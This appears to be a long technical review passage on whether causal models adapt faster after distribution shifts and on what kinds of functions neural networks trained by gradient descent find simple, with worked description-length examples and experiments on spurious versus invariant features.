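Perry and colleagues had to run a statistical test for every pair of environments to count the mechanisms that changed in the protein data. An alternative without these tests is to measure how quickly a model recovers when the environment changes. Bengio, Deleu and colleagues (2019), in *A Meta-Transfer Objective for Learning to Disentangle Causal Mechanisms*, proposed that a model with the correct causal structure recovers fastest.

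### Adaptation speed as description length

Suppose two models have learned the same joint distribution. The causal model stores it as P(X)P(Y | X) and the anticausal model as P(Y)P(X | Y), each with separate parameters for its two factors. When the environment changes, both models initially predict equally badly because they still represent the old distribution. With enough new data they again perform equally well, so their performance can differ only while they are adapting.

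We can measure this difference in bits. If a model predicts each new example before training on it, its total loss is a prequential code length, and the excess over the loss of the true new distribution is the number of bits needed to encode the change. If X and Y have ten values each and only P(X) changes, the causal model has to relearn 9 numbers and the anticausal model 99. With 1,000 examples, each number takes about 5 bits, so the causal model needs about 45 bits and the anticausal model about 495. This estimate assumes an efficient learner that uses no bits on unchanged numbers, which may not be true of gradient descent.

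### Two variables with ten values

Bengio and colleagues tested this case. They drew P(X) and each row of P(Y | X) at random and trained both models on a large dataset. They then replaced P(X) with a new random distribution and continued training both models on the new data. Over 10,000 runs, the median causal model improved faster. The gap was largest within the first 10 to 20 examples, and the two models eventually predicted equally well.

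Bengio and colleagues explain this using the gradient, which tells the training procedure how to adjust each parameter. Because P(Y | X) has not changed, the causal model's parameters for it are already the best possible, so their average gradient is zero. Individual examples still change them slightly, but in no consistent direction. Only the 9 numbers for P(X) have to change. Bengio and colleagues expected a smaller advantage if P(Y | X) changed instead, but in all their experiments they changed only the distribution of the cause.

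They also used adaptation speed to learn the causal direction. Their method stores its belief that X causes Y as σ(γ), where γ is an adjustable number and σ is an S-shaped function that turns it into a probability. After each change of environment, it adjusts γ to reduce

−log [σ(γ) L(X→Y) + (1 − σ(γ)) L(Y→X)]

Here L is the probability that a model gave to all the new examples, predicting each batch before training on it. The gradient with respect to γ is

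σ(γ) − σ(γ + Δ), where Δ = log L(X→Y) − log L(Y→X)

Δ is the difference between the two code lengths, and σ(γ + Δ) is the belief after updating by Bayes' rule. If the belief is 50 percent and the causal model's code is 2 bits shorter, Bayes' rule raises the belief to 80 percent. The method adjusts γ to move the belief part of the way there.

Each round used only 20 new examples, because later examples provide little information once the models agree. The belief approached certainty within 500 rounds, both for variables with 10 values and for variables with 100. Bengio and colleagues proved that the method converges to whichever direction has the higher average log L. It therefore finds the true direction only if the causal model adapts faster on average across the changes that occur.

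### Distance in parameter space

Le Priol, Bengio and colleagues (2021), in *An Analysis of the Adaptation Speed of Causal Models*, examined whether it does. They point out that counting parameters is not enough, because the usual guarantees for stochastic gradient descent do not depend on the number of parameters. They used this guarantee instead:

expected excess loss after T examples ≤ (‖θ₀ − θ*‖² / c + cB²) / (2√T)

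θ₀ stands for the parameters before adaptation and θ* for the nearest ones that fit the new distribution. The constant c sets the learning rate and B limits the size of the gradients. B is the same for both models, so the bounds differ mainly in the squared distance from θ₀ to θ*. A bound on the loss is not the loss itself, but in their experiments this distance correlated well with the loss after 100 training steps.

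The parameters are scores, meaning the logarithms of the probabilities, shifted so that they add up to zero within each distribution. If X and Y have K values each, a change in P(X) requires the causal model to update K scores and the anticausal model K² + K. Bayes' rule gives the distances:

log P(x | y) = log P(x) + log P(y | x) − log P(y)

For a given y, the last term is the same for every x, so the shift removes it. A change in the scores of P(X) therefore appears in full in each of the K distributions P(X | y). The anticausal model's squared distance includes this change K times, plus the change in P(Y), so it is at least K times the causal model's.

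### When the anticausal model adapts faster

The result is different when the effect changes. Le Priol and colleagues considered an intervention that gives Y a new distribution that does not depend on X. In the causal model, all K rows of P(Y | X) must change to this new distribution. In the anticausal model, only P(Y) must change to it, but the rows of P(X | Y) must all become equal to P(X).

The invented countries from earlier show both cases. In the first country, 10 percent of towns are high, and 20 percent of low towns and 80 percent of high towns are cool. Suppose that in a new environment the thermometers are inside buildings, where heating and air conditioning make the readings independent of altitude. With two values per variable, the squared distance is proportional to the squared change in log-odds, which gives these totals:

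| Change from the first country | Causal model | Anticausal model |
|---|---|---|
| High towns rise from 10% to 90% | 19.3 | 43.0 |
| Readings independent of altitude, 50% cool | 3.8 | 4.9 |
| Readings independent of altitude, 26% cool | 6.0 | 3.8 |
| Readings independent of altitude, 10% cool | 13.5 | 5.2 |

Removing the dependence between altitude and temperature adds 3.8 to both columns in the last three rows. The rest depends on how far the new distribution of readings is from the old one. That distance counts in two rows for the causal model and only once for the anticausal model, so the causal model starts farther away when the distance is large. In this example, the causal model starts closer if between 39 and 93 percent of the new readings are cool, and the anticausal model starts closer otherwise.

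With K values, each possible distribution of Y is a point in a space of K − 1 dimensions, and the interval from 39 to 93 percent becomes a ball:

causal distance² − anticausal distance² = (K − 1)(‖s* − c‖² − R²)

Here s* contains the scores of the new distribution, and the old joint distribution determines the ball's centre c and radius R. For large K, the centre is close to the average of the old rows of P(Y | X). The causal model has the shorter distance if s* lies inside the ball, and the anticausal model does if s* lies outside.

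The ball shrinks to a point if X and Y were independent before the change. The anticausal model then only has to update P(Y), while the causal model has to make the same update in all K rows, so its squared distance is K times greater. In this extreme case there is no dependence for a causal arrow to explain, but the ball is also small for many distributions in which X and Y depend on each other.

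Le Priol and colleagues confirmed this with variables that each took 20 values, drawing the mechanisms as Bengio and colleagues did. Most new distributions of the effect fell outside the ball, and the anticausal model adapted faster. Its lead was smaller than the causal model's after a change in the cause, so the causal model was still faster on average over five changes of each kind.

Even this average depends on how one draws the mechanisms. In Bengio and colleagues' scheme, the effect's distribution is an average of many random rows, so it is usually more even than the cause's. Anyone who knows the scheme can therefore guess, without seeing any change of environment, that the variable with the more even distribution is the effect. With ten values, this guess is wrong only about once in 1,000 times. Le Priol and colleagues therefore also tried a scheme that treats the two variables alike.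 Under that scheme, the causal model was only slightly ahead after a change in the cause and not ahead after a change in the effect. Losses were also about ten times larger after a change in the effect, so neither model was clearly better when averaged over both kinds of change.

The hypothesis that the causal model always adapts fastest is therefore false. When the models are tables of probabilities and the cause changes, the causal model's parameters do start closer to their new values than the anticausal model's. But someone trying to learn the causal direction does not know which variable is the cause, so they cannot check that the observed changes were changes in the cause.

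The counterexample is consistent with the argument from description length. After the thermometers move indoors, a short program can describe the new P(Y | X) as one distribution that applies at every altitude. Gradient descent on a table cannot reuse that distribution and has to learn it separately for each row. Adaptation speed measures description length only in the code that the model and its training procedure provide, and that code can repeat the same information K times.

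Parameter counts also fail to predict adaptation speed when a single row of P(Y | X) changes. The causal model has K scores to update and the anticausal model has K² + K, but the causal model had no significant advantage in experiments by Le Priol and colleagues. Most of the anticausal scores barely move, and they showed that the squared distance between the old and new scores is similar for the two models.

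### A third variable and continuous variables

*Adaptation Speed Analysis for Fairness-aware Causal Models* (Lin, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) adds a third variable, such as gender, that influences both the cause and the effect. Both models store this variable's distribution separately, so changing it slows both equally. The other results match those for two variables. The causal model adapted faster after a change in the cause, by at least a factor of K in squared distance, and the anticausal model usually adapted faster after a change in the effect. The gap was much smaller for variables with two values than for those with 10 or 20. Lin and colleagues took some of their starting distributions from real datasets but simulated all the changes, so the results do not show which kind of change is common in practice.

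For continuous variables, Bengio and colleagues tried a curved relation with added noise and a linear relation between normally distributed vectors. Their method found the causal direction in both, again with changes only in the cause. The linear case is more informative because a curved relation with added noise can reveal the direction without a change of environment.

Le Priol and colleagues also tested linear relations between normally distributed vectors with ten components each. The causal model adapted slightly faster after a change in the cause, and the two models adapted equally fast after a change in the effect. They proved that after a change in the cause, the anticausal model's parameters must move at least as far as the causal model's, but the proof covers only one way of writing the parameters. In the form their algorithm trained, the causal model's parameters usually, but not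 always, had the shorter distance to move. Adaptation speed thus depends on how the parameters are written, even when two models can represent the same distributions.

### Neural networks

Bengio and colleagues replaced their tables with small neural networks and recovered the graph for two variables within 50 to 100 changes of environment. Scherrer, Goyal and colleagues (2022) went up to 20 variables in *On the Generalization and Adaption Performance of Causal Models*. They trained one small network to predict each variable, varying only whether its inputs were the variable's causes, its effects, both, or all other variables. They then set one variable to random values, regardless of its causes, and continued training on the new data.

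Networks that used only causes, only effects or both adapted considerably faster than networks that used every variable. Those that used only causes were just slightly faster than the other two kinds, so the direction of the arrows explains little of the gain, most of which came from having few inputs. This is consistent with the two-variable results, because a variable that has causes is itself an effect, and setting it at random is therefore an intervention on an effect. The comparison is less direct, though, because the predictions of networks with inputs other than the causes do not in general multiply together to give the true joint distribution.

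The direction of prediction mattered more before any adaptation. When Scherrer and colleagues set a variable at random, it no longer carried information about its causes, so networks that used it to predict those causes could fail badly. Networks that predicted each variable only from its causes avoided this failure. But networks that used both causes and effects had the lowest average loss over all variables, because most of the effects they relied on were still informative.

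Speed in training steps also depends on the optimizer and the learning rate. In *Prequential MDL for Causal Structure Learning with Neural Networks*, Bornschein, Chiappa and colleagues (2021) suggest counting examples instead. They add up the prequential code lengths for all variables and choose the graph with the shortest total. For data from a chain A→B→C with five values per variable, graphs with an extra arrow predicted about as well as the true graph after 1,000 examples, but their total code lengths were by then over 70 bits longer. The difference came from the early examples, as in Bengio and colleagues' experiment.

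This approach needs no change of environment, but without one it often identifies only the equivalence class. On 20 random graphs with five variables and strongly nonlinear relations, the method found the correct class 12 times. On the protein data, its graph differed from a 20-arrow reference by 16 changes, compared with 19 and 22 for two other methods. A graph with no arrows would differ by 20, so this is a modest success.

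*Causal Direction from Convergence Time* (Tamim, 2026) measures how fast networks train from scratch rather than how fast they adapt. One network learns to predict Y from X and another to predict X from Y, and Tamim takes the direction of whichever first reaches a fixed error as causal. This method was correct in 26 of 30 runs on artificial data, but for one of the relations it was correct in only 6 of 30 when Tamim did not rescale the variables. In one example the backward network never reached the required error in 3,000 steps, so the test partly measures how well each variable can be predicted rather than how fast a network learns to predict it. The paper's proof compares a backward network that is still imperfect with a forward one that approaches perfection, so it does not establish a difference in speed.

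### Learned representations

All these experiments give the learner the right variables. Bengio and colleagues also tested a case where the learner had to find them. They rotated the cause and effect by 45 degrees, so each observed number was an equal mixture of the two. Neither direction has an advantage in these mixed variables. They then added an encoder that rotates the observations by an adjustable angle, and trained the angle together with γ to make adaptation fast. Over 1,000 rounds, the angle converged to a value that separated the cause from the effect.

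The encoder had one adjustable number and was known to need to learn a rotation, whereas an encoder for photographs may have millions of weights. Scherrer and colleagues left such inputs to future work but cite an earlier study by Ke and colleagues that compared how models adapt when they must learn the causal variables from images.

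## Measurements of which functions trained networks find simple

Like the tables in the adaptation experiments, neural networks trained by gradient descent do not simply learn whatever has the shortest program. Researchers have called a function simple if a short program computes it, if networks with random weights often compute it, if its output varies slowly as the input changes, or if networks learn to use it early in training. Many functions meet all four criteria, but some meet only the first, and a causal mechanism can be one of them.

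### Short programs and random weights

Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, compared the program length of functions with the probability that a network with random weights computes them. They used functions with seven yes-or-no inputs and one yes-or-no output. Seven inputs have 128 combinations, so each function can be described by a string of 128 bits, and there are 2¹²⁸ functions, or about 3 × 10³⁸.

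They approximated each string's Kolmogorov complexity with Lempel-Ziv compression, which cuts the string into pieces that have not occurred before and counts 7 bits for each piece. A repetitive string has few pieces, so its estimated complexity is low. Such strings are rare, since at most about one string in 500,000 has a description 20 or more bits shorter than the string.

To measure how often random weights produce each function, Valle Pérez and colleagues drew the weights of a small network at random, recorded which function it computed, and repeated this up to ten billion times. The frequencies followed a law under which the most common function appears in about 1 percent of draws, and all the common functions had low complexity. If all functions were equally likely, almost certainly none would have appeared twice. They estimated that the probabilities span 39 orders of magnitude, but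 ten billion draws can cover only about ten of these, so they extrapolated the rest.

The pattern fits a general bound from algorithmic information theory:

P(f) ≤ 2^(−aK(f) + b)

Here P(f) is the probability of the function f under random weights, K(f) is its approximate complexity, and a and b depend on the network but not on f. Under this bound, complicated functions must have low probability, but simple functions can have low probability too.

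Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam’s razor*, tested whether this preference explains why networks predict well. They trained networks on 64 of the 128 inputs and tested them on the other 64. There are 2⁶⁴ functions that fit the training half perfectly, and picking one at random would predict the other half no better than chance. To weaken the preference, they increased σ, the spread of the initial random weights, in networks whose units apply the S-shaped function tanh. Training usually found a function simpler than the target when σ was 1 and more complicated than the target when σ was 8. The σ = 8 network predicted simple targets much worse than the σ = 1 network, and both did badly on very complicated targets.

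Even with σ = 8, the simplest functions were about 10²⁵ times as likely as the average function. This bias did not make up for the greater number of complex functions, since the number with complexity K grows as 2^K. If each function has probability 2^(−K), the two effects cancel and every level of complexity is about equally likely, which is roughly what Mingard and colleagues found with σ = 1. If each had probability proportional to 2^(−0.8K), a random network would be about a million times as likely to compute a function of complexity 120 as one of complexity 20. The prior with σ = 1 is close to the one Lemeire assumed for nature's mechanisms, so a network with that prior would be well suited to a world like the one Lemeire described.

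Mingard and colleagues also predicted the complexity of the functions that training finds. For each level of complexity, they took the probability that a network with random weights computes a function of that complexity. They multiplied it by (1 − ε)^m, the chance that a function wrong on a share ε of inputs fits all m training examples. For example, a function that is wrong on 10 percent of inputs has about a 1 in 850 chance of fitting 64 examples. The predictions captured the main trends for both values of σ.

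However, they trained the networks with a version of gradient descent that focuses on the examples a network gets wrong. Valle Pérez and colleagues had introduced it because ordinary gradient descent often failed to fit some of these functions, even after many thousands of steps. A function's probability under random weights therefore does not fully predict whether ordinary training can find it. A larger σ also increased the test error on photographs and handwritten digits, but those networks were too big for the full calculation.

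### Slowly varying functions

One can write a function as a sum of waves, and a function that varies slowly consists mostly of waves with low frequencies. Teney, Hartmann and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Redshift*, measured complexity as the average frequency, weighted by the size of each wave:

complexity = Σ k × size(k) / Σ size(k)

where k is the frequency. A function made of a wave of size 3 at frequency 1 and a wave of size 1 at frequency 9 has complexity (3 + 9)/4 = 3. They applied this to networks with random weights, along with two other measures, one based on polynomials and one on Lempel-Ziv compression. All three were closely correlated.

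Spectral bias concerns the order in which a network learns the different frequencies in a function. *On the Activation Function Dependence of the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks* (2022) defines a network as having spectral bias if the low-frequency components of its error shrink faster than the high-frequency ones. In experiments reported in *On the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks* (2018), networks learned a sum of waves from the lowest frequency upwards, even when the highest frequency had ten times the amplitude of the lowest.

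Cao, Fang and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Understanding the Spectral Bias of Deep Learning*, proved that training reduces different components of the error at different, fixed rates. For very large networks with inputs spread evenly over a sphere, the slowly varying components are easier to learn. According to *The Convergence Rate of Neural Networks for Learned Functions of Different Frequencies* (2019), the time needed to learn frequency k grows as k² in shallow, very wide networks, so frequency 10 takes about 100 times as long as frequency 1. The same paper found that two-layer networks cannot represent odd frequencies if their units have no adjustable constant added to their inputs, so these networks fail on even some slowly varying functions.

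*On understanding and overcoming spectral biases of deep neural network learning methods* (2025) notes that networks keep their spectral bias under several different optimizers, while the standard iterative methods of numerical linear algebra have the opposite bias.

*Spectral Bias in Practice* (Fridovich-Keil, Gontijo-Lopes and Roelofs, 2021) found that image classifiers also have spectral bias, on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, a larger collection of photographs. But the changes to training that improved accuracy on CIFAR-10 tended to raise the learned function's frequency overall while lowering it near the examples of each class. A good classifier may need to vary little within a class and sharply between classes, so a lower overall frequency is not always better.

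### Features that gradient descent uses early

In some of the datasets that Shah and colleagues designed, several features each determine the label. One is linear, with positive values for one class and negative values for the other. The others are slab features, in which the two classes occupy alternating intervals. Separating the classes takes four cuts on a feature with five slabs and six on a feature with seven.

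To find out which features a trained network used, Shah and colleagues shuffled a feature's values among the examples and checked whether the predictions got worse. In one test, each example had one linear feature and 249 slab features. Shuffling all 249 slab features did not affect the predictions, but shuffling the linear feature reduced accuracy to chance. When Shah and colleagues removed the linear feature, the networks reached 100 percent accuracy, which shows that they could learn the slab features.

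In another test, the linear feature gave the right label only 95 percent of the time, while each seven-slab feature was always right. The networks still relied on the linear feature alone and got about 95 percent of new examples right. A learner that minimized description length would probably have chosen a slab feature instead. The linear feature leaves 10 percent of labels undecided, which adds 0.1 bits per label to the description. A slab feature needs five more cuts, and if each cut takes 10 bits to describe, the savings on labels offset those 50 bits after 500 examples. Shah and colleagues searched over four training settings, including the learning rate, but the preference remained.

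They also proved a version of the result for a network with one hidden layer, trained on data with a linear feature and a three-slab feature. The network soon classifies almost perfectly, while its weights on the slab feature have barely changed. This happens because the linear feature is correlated with the label from the first step, while the slab feature is uncorrelated with the label even though it determines it completely. The slab value is 0 in one class and −1 or 1 in the other, so it averages 0 in both.

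In a more realistic test, each image had a handwritten digit above a photograph of a car or truck. Four standard image networks used only the digit, even though one of them, GoogLeNet, reached 95.4 percent accuracy when trained on the photographs alone. Combining several networks or training on deliberately altered inputs did not help. In all these datasets, the researchers decided what counts as a feature. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, point out that the field had no general definition of a feature and give a rigorous account for networks with one hidden layer.

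### Parity, pseudorandom sequences and long linear rules

A lamp is wired to some of the 50 switches on a board so that it is on when an odd number of the connected switches are up, and flipping any one of them changes whether the lamp is on. Mathematicians call the function from switch positions to the lamp's state parity. A program that computes parity is short, because it only has to count the connected switches that are up and check whether the number is odd. Specifying which switches are connected takes 50 bits, so the whole program might take a few hundred.

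Suppose a network has to learn the wiring from examples in which every switch is up or down at random. The labels affect each step of gradient descent mainly through their correlations with quantities the network computes from the switches. For any such quantity between −1 and 1, the squared correlations with all 2⁵⁰ possible wirings add up to at most 1, so the correlation with a typical wiring is at most about 2⁻²⁵, or three in a hundred million. Chance correlations in a training set of a million examples are about one in a thousand, so the real one can't be detected. Detecting it would take about 10¹⁵ examples.

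The examples contain plenty of information, so the difficulty lies in the search method. Each example gives a linear equation modulo 2, and a computer can find the wiring from about 60 of them by Gaussian elimination. The prequential code length of the labels is about 50 bits in total for a learner that uses elimination, however many labels there are, but 1 bit per label for a network that learns nothing.

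Networks can learn the parity of a few bits. If a lamp's state is known to be the parity of three of 50 switches, there are only 19,600 possible sets of three, and a typical correlation can be as large as 0.7 percent, which is detectable with about 20,000 examples. Shah and colleagues mention that gradient methods fail in a related way on features with very many slabs, and they used only five or seven slabs in most of their experiments.

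A pseudorandom generator is even harder to learn than the lamp problem, which elimination can solve. It is a short program that expands a short starting number into a long sequence that no fast test can distinguish from coin tosses. A million bits of output might have a description of a few thousand bits, but Lempel-Ziv compression would not shorten them at all. Valle Pérez and colleagues exclude such outputs from their theory for this reason, and expect that networks cannot predict a good generator. This follows from the definition, because any learner that could predict the sequence in a reasonable time, whether or not it was a network, would itself be a fast test.

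A rule can also be long but easy to learn. Suppose a label depends on whether a weighted sum of 10,000 yes-or-no inputs is positive, and the weights follow no pattern. At 10 bits per weight, the rule takes 100,000 bits to describe. But the label's correlation with a typical input is about 0.008, which can be detected with about 15,000 examples, and gradient descent can adjust all the weights at once. Each label provides at most 1 bit, so learning every weight to full precision would take at least 100,000 labels, but a useful approximation needs fewer.

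| Function | Description length | Variation | Gradient descent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lamp connected to about half of 50 switches | A few hundred bits | Very fast | Fails |
| Output of a good pseudorandom generator | A few thousand bits | No visible pattern | Fails |
| Linear rule with 10,000 arbitrary weights | About 100,000 bits | Mostly slow | Succeeds |

Random weights would almost never produce any of these three functions exactly, so the probability of their doing so is not enough to determine which of the functions training can find.

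### How far the preference depends on design

A network's preference for slowly varying functions depends on its activation function, which each unit applies to the weighted sum of its inputs. ReLU, the most common, replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. In *Neural Redshift*, Teney and colleagues found that almost all ReLU networks with random weights compute slowly varying functions, regardless of depth or weight size. With tanh or sine activations, complexity rises steeply as depth or weight size increases. Skip connections, which carry a layer's input past it, lower the complexity, multiplying internal signals together raises it, and the number of units per layer has no effect. They also built a network with no preference among frequencies, but its functions looked like white noise when its weights were random, and it was practically useless for learning.

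Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, used an automated search to design the activation function. They represented it as a curve with about 50 adjustable points, trained a network with it, adjusted the curve to improve accuracy on held-out data, and repeated this with new random weights. On image classification, the new curves barely improved accuracy, and a search that started from ReLU ended close to GeLU, a smooth variant already in wide use.

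The results were different when the same networks had to predict the class as a number from 0 to 9, a task with many abrupt jumps. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing pictures, accuracy rose from 53.1 percent with ReLU to 57.2 percent. The gains were much larger on 22 small arithmetic tasks, such as adding two numbers and taking the remainder after division by 27, where a single activation function designed for all 22 raised average accuracy from 19.9 to 61.5 percent. Networks learned addition with remainders about ten times faster with an activation function designed for that task, which looked like a sine wave. This operation has a very short program, but its output repeatedly returns to zero as the inputs grow, as a sine wave does. Using such a function in effect moved part of the task's description from the weights into the network's design.

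Teney and colleagues also used images that combined a digit with a photograph, as Shah and colleagues had. A ReLU network relied on the digit and did no better than chance when only the photograph was informative. A different activation function made the network rely more on the photograph. But designing that function required held-out data in which the digit was useless, and with enough training the network went back to relying mostly on the digit.

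*A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* (Chang, Wang and Sun, 2025) studied larger networks from CLIP, OpenAI's system for matching images with text. It measured how sensitive a network is to changes in an image's coarse structure relative to changes in its fine detail. In ResNet-50, one of the networks, replacing ReLU with increasingly smooth versions raised this ratio from 1.59 to 2.42. An older measure, based on how much the output varies between two images, stayed at 0.31 or 0.32 throughout, so the apparent change in preference depends on the measure.

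A moderately smoother activation function raised ResNet-50's average accuracy on CIFAR-10 and two newer versions of its test set from 90.7 to 92.1 percent. But its accuracy against one standard attack, which alters images slightly to cause errors, fell from 41.2 to 26.6 percent. Chang and colleagues also tested networks on animal photographs from automatic cameras, using a score that weights each species equally. With the setting that had the best average score, ResNet-50 improved from 42.5 to 46.2 on familiar kinds of data but fell from 27.4 to 27.0 on the shifted data. The larger ResNet-101 improved on both. A stronger preference for coarse structure therefore doesn't guarantee better performance in a new environment. Coarse structure can also be spurious, such as the water behind a bird in a photograph.

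### The case for a general preference for short descriptions

Despite these differences, networks may still approximate a general preference for short descriptions, as Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) argue in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*. No learner can beat guessing on average over all possible labellings, but almost all of those labellings are incompressible. According to the paper, the labellings in real data tend to be compressible, and networks favour compressible ones.

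One experiment tested GPT-3, an early large language model, on number sequences generated by short formulas, such as (2 + i) × i, which gives 0, 3, 8, 15 and so on. The probability GPT-3 assigned to a sequence fell exponentially with the length of its shortest formula, and larger versions of the model assigned simple sequences higher probabilities than smaller ones did. GPT-2, an older model, also favoured repetitive sequences when its weights were random and it had seen no text, so GPT-3's preference may not come only from the text it learned from.

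Goldblum and colleagues also rearranged tables of data, such as records of airline delays, into images and gave them to networks designed for photographs. The networks predicted well even though neighbouring pixels had nothing to do with each other. To explain this, they used a bound that holds with probability 1 − δ:

test error ≤ training error + √[(K ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2n]

K is the length in bits of the compressed network and n is the number of training examples. If a network compresses to 1,000 bits and is trained on 50,000 examples, its test error exceeds its training error by at most about 8 percentage points, with 95 percent confidence. For these tables, the bounds came close to the actual test errors.

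This is good evidence that networks find compressible solutions when the data have them and training can reach them, but weaker evidence that they find the shortest ones. Repetitive sequences are simple by almost any measure, so results on them cannot distinguish a preference for short programs from the other preferences. The bound applies to the solution the network found, and there may be a much shorter one that training could not reach. Valle Pérez and colleagues make a more direct argument. Their networks learned some functions that scored as highly complex under Lempel-Ziv compression, which suggests that networks can learn patterns the compressor misses. But they had generated those functions with random networks of the same design, so the functions were probably easy for that design in particular.

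Goldblum and colleagues acknowledge another limit. A transformer, the type of network behind most language models, does a fixed amount of computation for each piece of text it produces, so it cannot run many short algorithms that need more steps. It may instead learn a shortcut that fails on new cases. Writing out intermediate steps gives it more computation, though still a finite amount. Teney and colleagues accept that a preference for simple functions works well on average, but their arithmetic tasks are exceptions.

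### Short mechanisms that training misses

The lamp is an ordinary causal mechanism whose switches determine its state in every building with the same wiring. The rule takes a few hundred bits to describe. Suppose that in the training data a fan runs when the lamp is on and stops when it is off, except in 5 percent of cases, while in other buildings the two are unrelated. Predicting the lamp from the fan leaves about 0.29 bits per label to encode. If the wiring takes 300 bits to describe, it gives the shorter code after about 1,000 examples. With 100,000 examples, the code based on the wiring takes 300 bits and the code based on the fan takes about 28,600.

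Gradient descent would nevertheless learn to use the fan, because it gets almost no signal from the switches. More data from the same building would increase the number of bits the wiring saves, but wouldn't make the wiring easier to find. To predict what a network will learn, one has to measure code lengths with the network itself, as Marty and colleagues do in their experiments on feature choice.

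## Experiments on when networks switch between spurious and invariant features

Marty and colleagues use a network's own code lengths to predict which feature it will rely on at each dataset size.

### A window of dataset sizes

In their model, the learner picks the predictor p that minimizes

L(p) + N × (excess bits per label)

L(p) is the description length of p for that learner, and N is the number of training examples. The excess is the average number of extra bits per label when using p instead of the best possible predictor for the same mixture of environments. The excess is counted for every example, while L(p) is counted only once, so longer and more accurate predictors are favored as the data grow.

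Suppose photographs of birds come from several nature reserves, and in some of them the usual relation between bird and background is reversed. One predictor uses only the background and another only the bird. A third infers the reserve from small details, such as the marks each camera leaves, and combines the bird with the background rule for that reserve. With invented costs, the totals are:

| Predictor | Description (bits) | Excess per label (bits) | Total, 10,000 photographs | Total, 100,000 | Total, 2,000,000 |
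|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Background (spurious) | 100 | 0.30 | 3,100 | 30,100 | 600,100 |
| Bird (invariant) | 5,000 | 0.05 | 5,500 | 10,000 | 105,000 |
| Reserve, background and bird | 50,000 | 0 | 50,000 | 50,000 | 50,000 |

The bird predictor needs 4,900 more bits than the background predictor but saves 0.25 bits per label, so its total description is shorter once N exceeds 19,600. The reserve predictor needs 45,000 more bits than the bird predictor and saves a further 0.05 bits per label, so its total is the shortest once N exceeds 900,000. A learner that minimizes description length therefore uses the invariant feature, the bird, when N is between 19,600 and 900,000. With more data it uses the reserve predictor, which may fail in a reserve absent from the training data.

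More varied reserves make the background less useful. If the background predictor's excess rises from 0.30 to 0.55 bits, the window opens at 9,800 photographs instead of 19,600. Unreliable labels narrow the window from both sides. If the bird predictor's excess doubles to 0.10 bits, the window runs only from 24,500 to 450,000 photographs. If the bird determines the label completely, the window never closes, because identifying the reserve cannot improve the prediction.

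In some cases the window doesn't exist. If the reserve predictor took only 5,900 bits, it would overtake the bird predictor at 18,000 photographs, before the bird predictor had overtaken the background. The learner would then go straight from one unreliable predictor to the other. In the original Colored MNIST, shape takes more bits to describe than colour and also fits the pooled labels less well, so there is no window at any amount of data.

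### The test on handwritten digits

Marty and colleagues tested the model on a new version of Colored MNIST, built from a collection of 280,000 handwritten digits. The task is again to tell whether a digit is at least 5. Two environments assign red and green to the labels in opposite ways.

In one scenario, the digit always determines the label and 75 percent of images come from the same environment. Colour then predicts the label correctly 75 percent of the time, and encoding the labels from colour takes 0.81 more bits per label than encoding them from the digit. The model therefore predicts a switch from colour to digit as the dataset grows.

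In the other scenario, the environments are equally common, so colour alone does not predict the label. The digit gives the right label 85 percent of the time, which leaves 0.61 bits of uncertainty per label. Each image also has a watermark, a column of 32 black or white pixels at its right edge, drawn from 50 patterns specific to its environment. A network that has learned which environment each of the 100 patterns belongs to can predict the label from the colour without error. The model predicts that the network will switch away from the digit.

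To estimate the description length of a predictor, Marty and colleagues shuffled the cues it does not use and trained new networks on larger and larger samples. They added up the excess loss on new examples, as in the prequential code. They also included partly trained predictors, which have shorter descriptions but fit less well. For example, a network may learn a few rough strokes of the digits long before it can handle all kinds of handwriting.

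They then trained networks on the original images at many dataset sizes, and shuffled one cue at a time to see how far accuracy fell. They counted a switch at the dataset size where shuffling the new cue began to reduce accuracy more than shuffling the old one. In both scenarios, the networks switched near the predicted size. In the watermark scenario, the networks relied most on the digit at intermediate sizes. Across versions of the task with different amounts of noise and numbers of watermark patterns, the correlation between predicted and observed switching points was 0.976.

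The networks switched more gradually than the model predicts. The model compares predictors that use separate sets of cues, while a real network can use a little of the old cue and a little of the new one. Marty and colleagues acknowledge this limit. They also acknowledge that they used only small, fully connected networks on a toy task, because each estimate requires training many networks from scratch.

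If shuffling the unused cues does not change a predictor's loss, the shortest total for each cue at N examples is its prequential code length, the sum of the losses while learning from that cue alone. The model therefore predicts that a network will rely on the cue with the smallest sum. Another possible rule is that it will rely on the cue that predicts best on its own after N examples. Suppose a network that learns from the birds alone guesses blindly at first and then suddenly predicts well. A description of 5,000 bits corresponds to about 5,300 blind guesses. After that, the bird predicts better than the background, but its sum is smaller only from 19,600 examples. The correlation can't separate the two rules, because a change in the task would usually move both switching points in the same direction. Marty and colleagues also report that the predicted sizes were close to the observed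 ones, which favours the sum, but they did not compare the two rules.

The experiment uses the same kind of network to measure each cue's complexity and to choose between cues, so it shows that a network's behaviour with single cues predicts its behaviour when cues compete. It does not show that the chosen feature is simple in any wider sense. A program that looked up watermarks in a list would need only about 100 bits to record which environment each pattern belongs to, and a little more to specify where to look. That is probably far less than any program needs to recognize digits. For such a learner, the watermark would be simpler than the digit, so there would be no window.

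### Similar switches in transformers

Two studies of transformers found the same kind of trade-off between fit and complexity, but they did not measure complexity by how fast a network learns. Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, trained transformers on tasks such as predicting the next ball drawn from an urn. A general strategy estimates the urn's contents from the balls drawn so far, and works for any urn. A memorizing strategy stores the contents of every training urn and infers which one the balls come from. It predicts better on those urns but fails on new ones, much like the predictor that identifies the reserve.

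With few training urns, the networks memorized them. With an intermediate number, they first used the general strategy and later switched to memorizing. Wurgaft and colleagues modelled the log-odds of memorizing as

γ N^(1−α) × (loss advantage) − ln 2 × (K_M^β − K_G^β)

where N is the number of training steps, each on new sequences. K_M and K_G are the complexities of the memorizing and general strategies, estimated by applying ordinary file compressors to the code and data that each strategy needs. They fitted only α, β and γ to the networks' predictions. The model's odds then had correlations of 0.98 to 0.99 with how close the networks actually were to each strategy, on three kinds of task.

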